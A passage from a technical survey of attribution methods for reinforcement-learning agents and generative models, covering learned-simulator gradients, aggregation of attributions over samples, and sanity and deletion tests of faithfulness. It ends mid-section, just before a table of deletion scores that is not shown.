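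To test the idea, they trained two agents on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of the eight features found in each agent were interpretable. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
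| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

The trend is strong above 1,000 levels, but the ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75% interpretable. The raters could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value estimates were, and they stopped rating once they considered the trend clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also can't show whether variety makes features interpretable directly or only by making the agent better at new levels, because interpretability and performance on new levels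 rose together.

### Searching for revealing frames

Attribution methods explain an agent's output for a frame someone has already chosen. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) instead search for frames that reveal something about the agent. They got meaningless images when they adjusted pixels directly to raise one of the agent's outputs, so they trained a VAE-like generator on 10,000 frames and adjusted its latent variables.

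An ordinary VAE tends to blur small objects such as the ball in Pong, because a few pixels hardly affect its average error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each pixel by a saliency map of the agent. They also added a term that penalized any difference between the agent's outputs for the original and reconstructed frames. They checked the reconstructions by letting the agent play while seeing only those frames.

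| Frames the agent saw | Score in Pong | Score in Q*bert | Score in Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 64 | 108 |
| Ordinary VAE | −8 | 26 | 95 |
| Saliency weighting only | 4 | 28 | 98 |
| Both terms | 14 | 31 | 109 |

The reconstructions kept the information the agent needed in Pong and Atlantis, but in Q*bert they lost enough to halve the agent's score. Frames generated for Q*bert are therefore less reliable for explaining the agent's behavior.

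The search uses gradient descent on the latent variables, with a penalty for straying from the distribution that the generator was trained on. To find situations that the agent considers hopeless, for example, it lowers a smooth version of the highest Q-value,

$$T^-(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true maximum. If even the best action has a low value, the agent expects to do badly whatever it does.

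For each action in the submarine game Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which that action had a high Q-value. Many of these frames showed almost no oxygen, even for actions other than surfacing. They inferred that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air, and when they watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death.

They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. Of 16 generated frames that the agent rated as bad, some showed other cars and red lights, but none showed a car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent didn't recognize this danger and moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, where it ran people over.

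The second test confirms the flaw, but the missing frames were weak evidence for it. If the generator was trained only on scenes with careful pedestrians, it may have been unable to draw near-collisions, so none would appear however bad the agent considered them. Rupprecht and colleagues show that the generator produces new images. In 73% of generated driving frames, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the closest training frame. But pixel differences can't show whether the new scenes are possible.

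### Gradients through a simulated game

Sharkey and colleagues extend the search from single frames to sequences. Their project began at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for new collaborators. The draft still lacks many figures and all the statistics for the main test, so its results are best read as early observations.

They train a VAE whose decoder contains both the agent and a simulator of CoinRun. The simulator is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 1,024 units. Generating a sequence works as follows:

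1. The latent vector sets up a scene in the simulator, which draws the first frame.
2. The agent receives the frame, updates its memory and chooses an action.
3. The simulator takes in the action, updates its own state and draws the next frame.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the end of the sequence.

The agent's weights stay frozen while the VAE trains, so the decoder can improve only by learning how the game works. Because every part is now a neural network, gradients can flow back from a late action through the simulated game to earlier frames. Sharkey and colleagues use this in three ways.

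| Purpose | Attributed or optimized quantity | Differentiated with respect to |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sequences | Value estimate, actions or hidden neurons | The VAE's latent vector |
| Explaining one action | The action at one step | Observations and the agent's hidden states |
| Explaining a behaviour | Similarity to an average example | Observations and the agent's hidden states |

For the first purpose, they adjust the latent vector until the simulated agent does something of interest. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, lists sequences with a high or low value estimate, sequences in which the estimate rises or falls, and sequences with chosen actions. Sequences that strongly activated a single neuron in the agent's memory were hard to interpret because each neuron responded to several things, so the researchers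 switched to directions that account for much of the variation in the neurons' activity. They measure how much such a direction contributes to an action by computing its alignment with the gradient of the action with respect to the memory.

Their example of a map for a single sequence shows an agent jumping over a buzzsaw at step 20. In the frames just before the jump, the buzzsaw's pixels contribute to it, as does a direction in the agent's memory that responds to buzzsaws. This is sensible, but it doesn't demonstrate the advantage of the simulator, because a map of the current frame, or gradients through the agent's memory alone, might have highlighted the same buzzsaw. A better example would be an action that depends on how an earlier action changed the game.

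To explain a behaviour such as "jumping onto a chasm island", Sharkey and colleagues collect many instances. At each step they record a vector containing the simulator's activity and the agent's action logits, and they average these vectors over the instances. If $c_k$ is the average at step $k$ and $u_k$ the vector in the sequence to explain, one way to write the score is

$$S = \sum_k c_k \cdot u_k$$

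The gradient of $S$ with respect to earlier pixels and memory directions then gives a single attribution for the whole behaviour. The average only defines the score, so the map still describes one sequence.

This resembles Brocki and Chung's concept score, except that they subtract the average of examples without the concept, whereas Sharkey and colleagues describe no subtraction. The agent runs to the right in nearly all CoinRun play, so without one, pixels that keep it running could get credit for "jumping onto a chasm island". The vectors also include the simulator's own units, so the score depends partly on how the simulator represents the game.

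To test their interpretations, Sharkey and colleagues changed the agent's memory. Whenever the memory moved in the direction for buzzsaws, they moved it in the direction for boxes instead, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, although the draft includes no numbers. In a second test, they replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for an empty chasm, and more agents died in chasms. As described, that replacement should make the agent more cautious. The result makes sense if they swapped the two directions, so that an empty chasm also looked to the agent like one containing an island.

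These tests concern the agent's memory, not the gradients through the simulated game. Sharkey and colleagues also seem to have run them inside the simulator, where a "death" is only a prediction. Repeating the exchange in the real game would take little extra work and show whether the results hold there.

The simulator always uses the agent's most probable action, so it leaves out the less likely actions that a stochastic policy sometimes takes. Switching between actions is a discrete jump, so it has no useful gradient. Sharkey and colleagues still pass gradients through the choice of action, which requires an approximation that they don't specify.

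### When the simulator is wrong

A gradient through a learned simulator describes the simulator, and it describes the real environment only where the two respond to changes in the same way. Accurate predictions don't guarantee this. In the road example, the agent always moves by $-0.5$ times its position, so in recorded play $s_2 = s_1 + a_1$ always equals both $0.5\, s_1$ and $-a_1$. A simulator could learn any of these three rules and predict recorded play equally well.

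| Simulator's rule for $s_2$ | Error on recorded play | Attribution of $a_2$ to $o_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1 + a_1$ (correct) | 0 | 0.25 |
| $0.5\, s_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $-a_1$ | 0 | −0.25 |

All three rules predict every recorded episode perfectly, yet one misses the first observation's influence and another reverses its sign. Recordings of different behaviour would expose the two wrong rules. Sharkey and colleagues tested their simulator with an untrained agent and with an agent that always jumps right, and found that the game still behaved roughly realistically. This suggests that the simulator had learned to respond to actions, although the judgement of realism applies to its frames and not to its gradients.

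Model-based reinforcement learning has the same problem, because many of its methods train an agent with gradients through a learned model of the environment. According to *Gradient Information Matters in Policy Optimization by Back-propagating through Model*, these models are usually trained without accounting for errors in their gradients, so the gradients are not guaranteed to be accurate. *World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an inaccurate model can lead an agent to learn behaviour that works only inside the model.

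The error can grow with the number of simulated steps. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) measured it in a simple system whose exact gradient is known, and found that long simulations magnified the model's errors. An attribution that goes back two steps is therefore more trustworthy than one that goes back twenty.

Even smooth, stable gradients may be wrong. In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) trained several models on the same recordings of a chaotic double pendulum. The true gradient of the final state with respect to the first action grew exponentially with the length of the episode. A model that predicted each state from the earlier ones also had exploding gradients. Another, which predicted later states directly from the starting state and the actions, had stable gradients and was better for training. For attribution, the stable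 gradients would understate how sensitive the real pendulum is, but the true ones aren't much more useful because they describe only changes too small to matter.

One partial remedy is to keep the simulation close to a real episode. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned model $f$ only to predict how a recorded episode would change:

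$$s_{t+1} = \hat{s}_{t+1} + f(s_t, a_t) - f(\hat{s}_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

Hats mark the recorded states and actions. If the agent repeats the recorded actions, the two model terms cancel and the simulation reproduces the episode exactly. An attribution would then at least concern frames that occurred. But the gradient with respect to the action still comes from $f$, so the rule $s_2 = -a_1$ would give the wrong sign.

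In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how an observed episode would have differed under other actions, with the same random events. They find this easier to learn than ordinary prediction when the environment's own changes are harder to predict than the effects of actions. Such a model might also give better attributions, because it is trained directly to predict the effects of actions.

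CoinRun was a fairly easy game for a learned simulator, but it still caused difficulties. Sharkey and colleagues replaced the game's backgrounds with plain black, and the simulated game sometimes continued after the agent had reached the coin. A richer game, CaveFlyer, seemed too difficult for a simulator of that size, though they expected newer architectures to do better.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a learned model to produce pictures instead of gradients. A reverse model generates the earlier state in which the agent would have chosen a different action, such as the one a user expected. People may find a picture easier to judge than a heatmap, but a faulty model can generate a state in which the agent would not choose that action.

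When the real environment is a program that can restart from a saved state, researchers can check an attribution without trusting the simulator. If a map attributes a jump at step 20 to a buzzsaw at step 5, they can remove the buzzsaw at that step in the real game and see whether the agent still jumps. Kim and Park's reruns of robot episodes work this way and need no gradients, but they took thousands of episodes per task. Researchers could reduce that number by using a learned simulator to choose the few changes worth testing.

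## Aggregating samples before or after attribution

A generative model or a stochastic policy can produce many different outputs from the same input. An analyst with a hundred responses to one prompt will usually want a single attribution, and can get it in two ways. Aggregation before attribution combines the samples, their latents or their scores, then computes one attribution for the combination. Aggregation after attribution computes one attribution per sample, then combines the maps. Depending on what the analyst averages, the two methods can give identical or contradictory attributions.

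### When the order makes no difference

Suppose $m$ samples have the scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$, all of them functions of the same fixed input $x$. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla \Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_k f_k(x) \Big) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_k \nabla f_k(x)$$

Gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are also linear in the score, so the same holds for them as long as every sample uses the same baseline.

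SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, depends on this identity. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image many times and averages the gradients, which removes much of the speckle from a plain gradient map. Because $x + \epsilon$ moves whenever $x$ does, the average gradient equals the gradient of the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon[f(x + \epsilon)]$$

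A SmoothGrad map is therefore the exact gradient of a slightly different function, the model's score averaged over a neighbourhood of the image. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) equivalently describes averaging over Gaussian noise as convolution with a smoothing kernel.

The identity fails if the score jumps. For example, suppose $f$ is 1 for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Almost every noisy copy has a gradient of 0, so the average gradient is 0. But the average score is the probability that a noisy copy is positive, which rises with $x$ at a rate of 0.40 at $x = 0$.

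The order also matters when gradients are multiplied by the input. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 2$ with the same noise, the average gradient is 4, and multiplying it by the input gives 8. Multiplying each noisy copy's gradient by that copy's value before averaging gives $2(2^2 + 1) = 10$. DAVE, which explains image classifiers built on transformers, averages first, then multiplies by the original image.

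DAVE also averages over small shifts and rotations of the image, reversing each one on the saliency map before averaging. These classifiers cut an image into square patches, which tends to leave a grid pattern on the maps. The grid does not move with the object, so realigning the maps lines up the object but not the grid. The choice of alignment therefore affects which patterns remain after averaging.

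### Averaging latents or baselines

Computing the gradient at the mean of several samples can give a different result from averaging the gradients at each sample. Suppose a score depends on one latent variable, $f(z) = z^3$, and the two samples are $z = 1$ and $z = -1$. The gradient is $3z^2$, which is 3 for both samples, so the mean gradient is 3. The mean latent is 0, where the gradient is 0. Aggregating before attribution would suggest that the latent has no effect on the score, although it has a strong effect at both samples.

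A Taylor expansion shows how large the gap is:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(z)] \approx f'(\bar{z}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \operatorname{Var}(z)\, f'''(\bar{z})$$

In the example, the variance is 1 and the third derivative is 6, which gives the gap of 3. The gap is zero if $f$ is linear or quadratic, and small if the samples lie close together.

An averaged latent may also be unlike the latents the generator normally receives. A vector of 512 independent standard normal latents has a length of about 22.6, but the mean of 100 such vectors has a length of about 2.3. Brocki and Chung's concept vectors and the averaged behaviours in Sharkey and colleagues' draft avoid this problem because the averages only define the score, and the gradient still comes from a real example.

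The same choice arises with baselines. Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines $x'$ drawn from the training data $D$:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

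To estimate it, a program repeatedly draws one training example and one random point on the line from that example to the input, computes the term in brackets, and averages the results. The attributions sum to the score at the input minus the average score over the baselines.

Using the average training example as a single baseline can give different attributions from averaging the attributions over many baselines. For the function $x_1 x_2 + x_1$ from the first section, at the input $(2, 3)$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives attributions of $(5, 3)$ and the baseline $(2, 2)$ gives $(0, 2)$. These attributions average to $(2.5, 2.5)$, but the average baseline, $(1, 1)$, gives $(3, 3)$. The totals differ because the function's score at the average baseline is 2, whereas the average of the two baseline scores is 3. For photographs, the average baseline would be a grey blur, and the model's score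 on it could be far from its typical score.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients on a synthetic dataset with correlated features, using 18 measures based on keeping or removing features. Expected gradients did better on 17, mostly by a few percent. The reported p-value of 0.00007 was calculated as if the 18 measures were independent, but they are variations of one test on the same data, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

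### Averaging probabilities

Suppose a language model writes reasoning before it answers, and an analyst samples two pieces of reasoning for the same prompt. The model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The analyst holds each piece of reasoning fixed and computes the gradient of the log-probability of "yes" with respect to one prompt word, which is $+1$ in the first case and $-1$ in the second.

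The mean log-probability has a gradient of $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$. If the analyst averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm, the gradient is

$$\nabla \log \Big( \frac{1}{m} \sum_k p_k \Big) = \frac{\sum_k p_k \nabla \log p_k}{\sum_k p_k} = \frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1)}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.8$$

The second calculation weights each sample by how probable it made the answer. It is better for explaining why the model tends to say "yes", because the model's overall probability of an answer is the average of that answer's probability over the model's possible reasoning. The mean log-probability instead weights every sample equally, including those whose reasoning almost never leads to "yes".

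An analyst can get the same weights by sampling complete runs and keeping only those that end in "yes". If the model is equally likely to write either piece of reasoning, nine out of ten of the remaining runs will contain the first, and a plain average of their gradients will be close to 0.8.

### When the input changes which samples occur

So far the samples have stayed fixed while the input changed. In reality, a different prompt also makes the model write different text. Let $s(x, y)$ be a score for output $y$, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability of that output. The product rule, together with $\nabla p = p \nabla \log p$, gives

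$$\nabla_x \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, s(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_x s(x, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[s(x, y)\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average attribution on fixed samples. The second, the score-function term, measures how the input changes the probability of each sample.

For some questions, the whole attribution comes from the second term. Suppose $s$ is 1 for a rude response and 0 for a polite one, and a separate program judges rudeness from the response alone. The prompt can't change the rudeness of a finished text, so attribution on fixed samples gives every prompt word a score of 0. Suppose also that 20% of responses are rude, and that the log-probability of a rude response has a gradient of 1 with respect to one prompt word. The score-function term for that word is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$.

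In the reasoning example, suppose the prompt word also has a gradient of $+0.4$ on the log-probability of the first piece of reasoning and $-0.4$ on that of the second. The gradient of the overall probability of "yes" is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.4) = 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56$$

Dividing by the overall probability of 0.5 gives a log-probability gradient of 1.12, compared with 0.8 when the reasoning was fixed. The extra 0.32 is the word's indirect effect, like the effect of "dog" on "noir" through "chien".

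The score-function term is hard to estimate from few samples. If every response scores between 100 and 101, each sample contributes about 100 times its log-gradient, and these large contributions almost cancel. Subtracting a constant from all the scores solves most of this problem without changing the expected result, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_x\, p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x 1 = 0$$

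This identity also means that averaging log-probability gradients over all of a model's own responses gives zero for every prompt word. Each response's map may be informative, but the average over a finite sample of responses contains only sampling error.

Image generators allow a simpler approach. A VAE or a diffusion model computes its output from the input and some random noise, $y = g(x, \epsilon)$, and the input doesn't affect how the noise is drawn. The analyst can keep the noise fixed, let the output change with the input, and differentiate through the whole generation process. The average of these gradients over noise samples equals the gradient of the average score, provided the score doesn't jump as the input changes. A language model's output can switch abruptly from one token to another, so this approach doesn't work directly for text.

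### Signs, absolute values and variances

How the analyst combines the per-sample maps can also change the feature ranking. The maps $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 1)$ average to $(0, 0.5)$, which ranks the second feature first. Their absolute values average to $(2, 0.5)$, which ranks the first feature first. The first feature has a large effect on both samples, but the effects have opposite signs and cancel in the signed average. The same cancellation affects Mohammad and Bayazıt's average effect when a latent shift adds glasses to some faces and removes them from others.

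Bertolini and colleagues used the mean, the mean absolute value and the variance to combine maps for the components of a representation. The same statistics can combine maps for different samples. The table shows each statistic for one feature's attributions in four samples.

| Attributions | Mean | Mean absolute value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
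| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same mean, and the first and last have the same variance. A variance map shows where a feature's importance varies across samples, so a feature that matters equally in every sample disappears from it. Bertolini and colleagues favour the variance because it produces sparser maps, and they find absolute values helpful for detecting features that a representation doesn't capture. They think the signed mean may be useful when the direction of the effect matters.

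Taking absolute values before averaging prevents random errors from canceling. If a feature has no real effect and its attributions are equally likely to be $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, their mean approaches 0 as the number of samples grows, but the mean absolute value stays at 0.1. Taking absolute values also breaks completeness. Reporting the signed mean alongside the mean absolute value avoids the worst misreadings, since a feature with a small mean and a large mean absolute value either raises the output for some samples and lowers it for others or has very noisy attributions.

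Rescaling maps before averaging them also changes the result. The maps $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ average to $(5, 0.5)$, but if a program first scales each map to a maximum of 1, as plotting software often does, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Values can't cancel in DAAM's sum over denoising steps, because attention weights are never negative.

### Averages that are always zero

Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contribution to the probability of an action averages to zero over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. In their framework, $v_s(C)$ is the average action probability over the visited states that match $s$ on the features in $C$. Averaging $v_s(C)$ over all visited states gives the agent's overall frequency of the action, whichever features are in $C$. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences $v_s(C \cup \{i\}) - v_s(C)$, and both terms in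 each difference have the same average, so the Shapley value averages to zero.

In the gridworld from the section on Shapley values, the contributions of $x$ to going east in squares 1 to 4 are 0.76, −0.24, −0.07 and −0.07. Their average, weighted by how often the agent visits each square, is

$$\tfrac{1}{7}(0.762) + \tfrac{2}{7}(-0.238 - 0.071 - 0.071) \approx 0$$

The $y$ coordinate's contribution also averages zero. The mean absolute contributions are 0.22 for $x$ and 0.08 for $y$, so the cancellation hides a difference between them.

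The proof also covers value estimates. It doesn't cover performance, because the performance score with all features hidden isn't an average over states. Beechey and colleagues suggest averaging over other sets of states, which works because the contributions then don't have to cancel. For example, in the two starting squares, 1 and 2, the agent goes east in $1/3$ of its moves, compared with $1/7$ overall. The average contributions of $x$ and $y$ over these two squares are 0.095 each, which add up to the difference of 0.19.

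They also consider averaging the Shapley values over actions in a single state, weighting each action by its probability. Because Shapley values are linear, the result is a set of Shapley values for the average action probability, but they regard its meaning as unclear. An unweighted sum over actions would be useless because the probabilities always sum to 1, so each feature's contributions to the different actions cancel out.

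Expected gradients attributions also average to zero for each feature if the analyst averages them over the same dataset that supplies the baselines. Every pair of examples then appears in both directions, and Integrated Gradients from $x'$ to $x$ is the negative of Integrated Gradients from $x$ to $x'$ because it covers the same line in the opposite direction. Erion and colleagues measure a feature's overall importance by its mean absolute attribution, which avoids this cancellation.

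Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, keep the signs and avoid the cancellation with weights. For examples with true values $y$ and predictions $f(x)$, their score for feature $j$ is

$$h_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_j(x)\,(y - \mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_{f(x)}\, \sigma_y}$$

where $\mu_y$ is the mean of $y$ and the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations. Examples with a below-average $y$ get a negative weight, so a feature that lowers the prediction when $y$ is low receives credit instead of cancelling out. With one feature, $f(x) = x$, and two examples with $x = y = 1$ and $x = y = -1$, the attributions are 1 and −1. Their plain average is 0, but the weighted one is 1. The scores of all features sum to the correlation between predictions and true values.

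In one application, a network predicted the contrast of a photograph from the brain activity of a person looking at it, with a correlation of 0.56. The first visual area of the brain had strongly positive scores, and the next three had negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen interpret the negative scores as adjustments that offset overestimates from the first area, so they don't expect the network to do better without the other three.

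The analyst can use the score itself as $y$, since there is no true value for a generative model's output. The total is then 1, and each feature's result is its share of the variation in the score.

Lelièvre and Chen warn that averages over a dataset make sense only if each feature keeps the same meaning from one example to the next. This is true of brain areas but not of pixels, since a cat can be anywhere in a photograph. The condition holds across responses to a single prompt because the prompt's words stay in place. It generally doesn't hold across different prompts unless they follow a template.

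### How many samples an average needs

The typical error of an average of $m$ independent maps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive guarantees for averages over altered copies of an image. If every attribution to a pixel lies in an interval of length $R$, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the error of its average is at most

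$$R \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with one unit of relevance at the output and passes it back through the network, with each neuron dividing its share among its inputs. In the LRP-β variant, a neuron gives $1 + \beta$ times its share to the inputs that raised its activation and $-\beta$ times its share to those that lowered it. The bound on $R$ for gradients grows with the size of the weights in every layer, while the bound for LRP-β doesn't depend on the weights and is 1 when $\beta = 0$.

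The guarantee is too weak to be useful for single pixels. With $R = 1$, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability requires 185 samples. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so one unit of relevance spread over them averages only 0.00002 per pixel. For $\beta = 1$ and a network of 50 layers, the bound on $R$ is about $10^{30}$.

Binder and colleagues ran experiments with 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers. For each photograph, they made two sets of copies with added noise or altered colours, averaged the maps in each set and measured the distance between the two averages. With 25 to 100 copies per set, the averages of squared gradients were between 69 and 78,000 times as far apart as those of LRP-β. Most of that gap reflects the two methods' different scales. After they rescaled every average map to length 1, the ratio was between 0.9 and 5.1.

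The ratios also suggest that squared gradients converge slowly. For one network with added noise, the ratio of their distance to that of LRP with $\beta = 0$ rose from 2,378 with 25 copies to 3,560 with 100. If the LRP distance halved, as theory predicts, the distance for squared gradients fell by only a quarter. Squaring probably lets a few copies with very large gradients dominate the average. For gradient times input, which involves no squaring, the ratio stayed at about 1,478.

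The right number of samples therefore depends on the method and the model. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples to draw maps of small images. When they used expected gradients to guide a model's training, one sample per image was enough, because the errors averaged out over many training steps. A simple check for any method is to split the samples in half and compare the two average maps, as in the experiment above. Agreement between the halves shows that the average is stable, but a stable map can still be unfaithful.

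These experiments used classifiers and altered copies of an image. Responses sampled from a language model can vary much more than noisy copies of a photograph, so aggregating over them may require more samples.

### One output, a tendency or a difference

To explain one event, such as a particular harmful response, an analyst should attribute the score of that response alone. Other samples show what the model might have written instead, so an average over them no longer explains that particular response. Averaging over noise added to the input, as in SmoothGrad, is still reasonable because the output being explained stays the same.

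Explaining a tendency, such as how often a model is rude, calls for aggregating samples before attribution. The attributed score is then the expected value over samples, and its gradient has to include the score-function term. Averaging attribution maps over fixed samples measures only how much the features typically matter once the output exists.

For a difference between groups of outputs, such as refusals and answers to one prompt, the two orders agree under the right conditions. The gradient of the log of a group's total probability, $P(G \mid x)$, is

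$$\nabla_x \log P(G \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x,\ y \in G)}\big[\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right side is the average gradient over the model's sampled responses in that group. Subtracting the average for answers from the average for refusals therefore estimates what makes a refusal more likely relative to an answer. Each $\log p(y \mid x)$ has to cover the whole response, including any reasoning.

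If the two groups cover every possible response, one group's average map is the other's multiplied by a negative constant. In the rudeness example, the word with a gradient of 1 for rude responses must have a gradient of $-0.25$ for polite ones, because $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.25) = 0$. Showing both maps would look like two pieces of evidence, although the second adds no evidence to the first.

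This shortcut is exact only for plain gradients. Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model at inputs between the baseline and the real prompt. The model would produce the responses in different proportions at those inputs, so samples drawn at the real prompt have the wrong weights.

Averages are most misleading when the outputs are multimodal, meaning that they form separate clusters. Suppose a robot steers left ($-1$) or right ($+1$) with equal probability to avoid an obstacle, and steers straight ahead (0) when there is none. Its mean action is 0 with or without the obstacle, so attributing the mean action gives the obstacle no credit, even though the obstacle determines what the robot does. The robot also never takes the mean action near an obstacle, because it would crash. Computing a separate map for each action gives the obstacle scores of $-1$ and $+1$, but these cancel in a signed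 average.

Diffusion policies, image generators, and language models that sometimes refuse often have outputs of this kind. A better approach is to cluster the samples by what the model produced, compute an average map for each cluster, and report how many samples each cluster contains. Clustering by the maps instead will tend to produce groups with different attributions even when the differences are only noise.

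## Testing whether attributions are faithful

Researchers have no list of correct attributions to check a new one against, so they test for properties a faithful attribution should have. It should change when the model changes. Removing its top-ranked features should change the model score being explained. If someone has deliberately made a model depend on a feature, the attribution should identify that feature.

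### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. A map that looks the same after all the weights have been randomized can't depend on anything the network learned. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks have learned no general relationship between images and labels, so their maps should differ from those of normally trained networks.

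The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, failed. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights. Brocki and Chung used Guided Backpropagation for some of their "smiling" maps, so the same test would be worth running on those.

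With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. The outline remained because both methods multiply gradients by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values $(0, 0, 5, 5)$. Gradients of $(1, -2, 3, 1)$ give the map $(0, 0, 15, 5)$, and random gradients of $(2, 1, -1, -4)$ give $(0, 0, -5, -20)$. Both maps highlight the last two pixels, because the first two stay zero whatever the weights are.

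Passing is a low bar. A method that drew meaningless speckle calculated from the weights would pass, since new weights would produce new speckle.

Failing the test is also not conclusive evidence against a method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome depends on the task. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If the maps of a trained network and a random network both outline it, they may look alike because of the picture rather than a fault in the method.

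They therefore built tasks in which the maps should differ. In one, they cut off the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. The Guided Backpropagation maps for this network clearly differed from those for a random network. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

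Guided Backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned. But the task can't fully explain its original failure, because the plain gradient's maps did change on the same images and networks. When an image contains one obvious object, Guided Backpropagation could still mislead an analyst who wants to know whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test is too weak a basis for choosing between the two methods, since both pass on suitable tasks.

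### Planting the answer

Yona and Greenfeld's tasks can also be used to check whether a map is correct, because their design determines what it should highlight. The hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added to Atari frames work the same way. Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw edit is a related check that changes the network instead of the data.

A planted answer is a reliable test of a map only to the extent that the model uses it. In a harder task, Yona and Greenfeld put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a fixed group of five classes. Their example maps highlighted only the espresso. However, the network was right only 77% of the time, so it may have used the wrong photograph on some pairs, and a map that highlighted the baboon would then be faithful. The task with added shapes has a different problem, which is that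 a correct map has no object to highlight when the right answer is "nothing added".

Researchers also tend to plant strong, simple dependences so they can be sure the model has them. A method that finds these may still miss a dependence that is weak or spread over many features.

### What a drop in the score can mean

Deletion and insertion tests work on any trained model, but the altered inputs may be unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, so the original network failed largely because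 such pictures were new to it.

A steep deletion curve can mean that a method found the important pixels or that it found the pixels whose replacement disturbs the network most.

The replacement value, or fill, also affects the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans, using three fixed fills and attention masking, which drops an image patch from the transformer's attention calculations so that the network receives no fill. The table shows deletion scores for three of the saliency methods, where lower is better.

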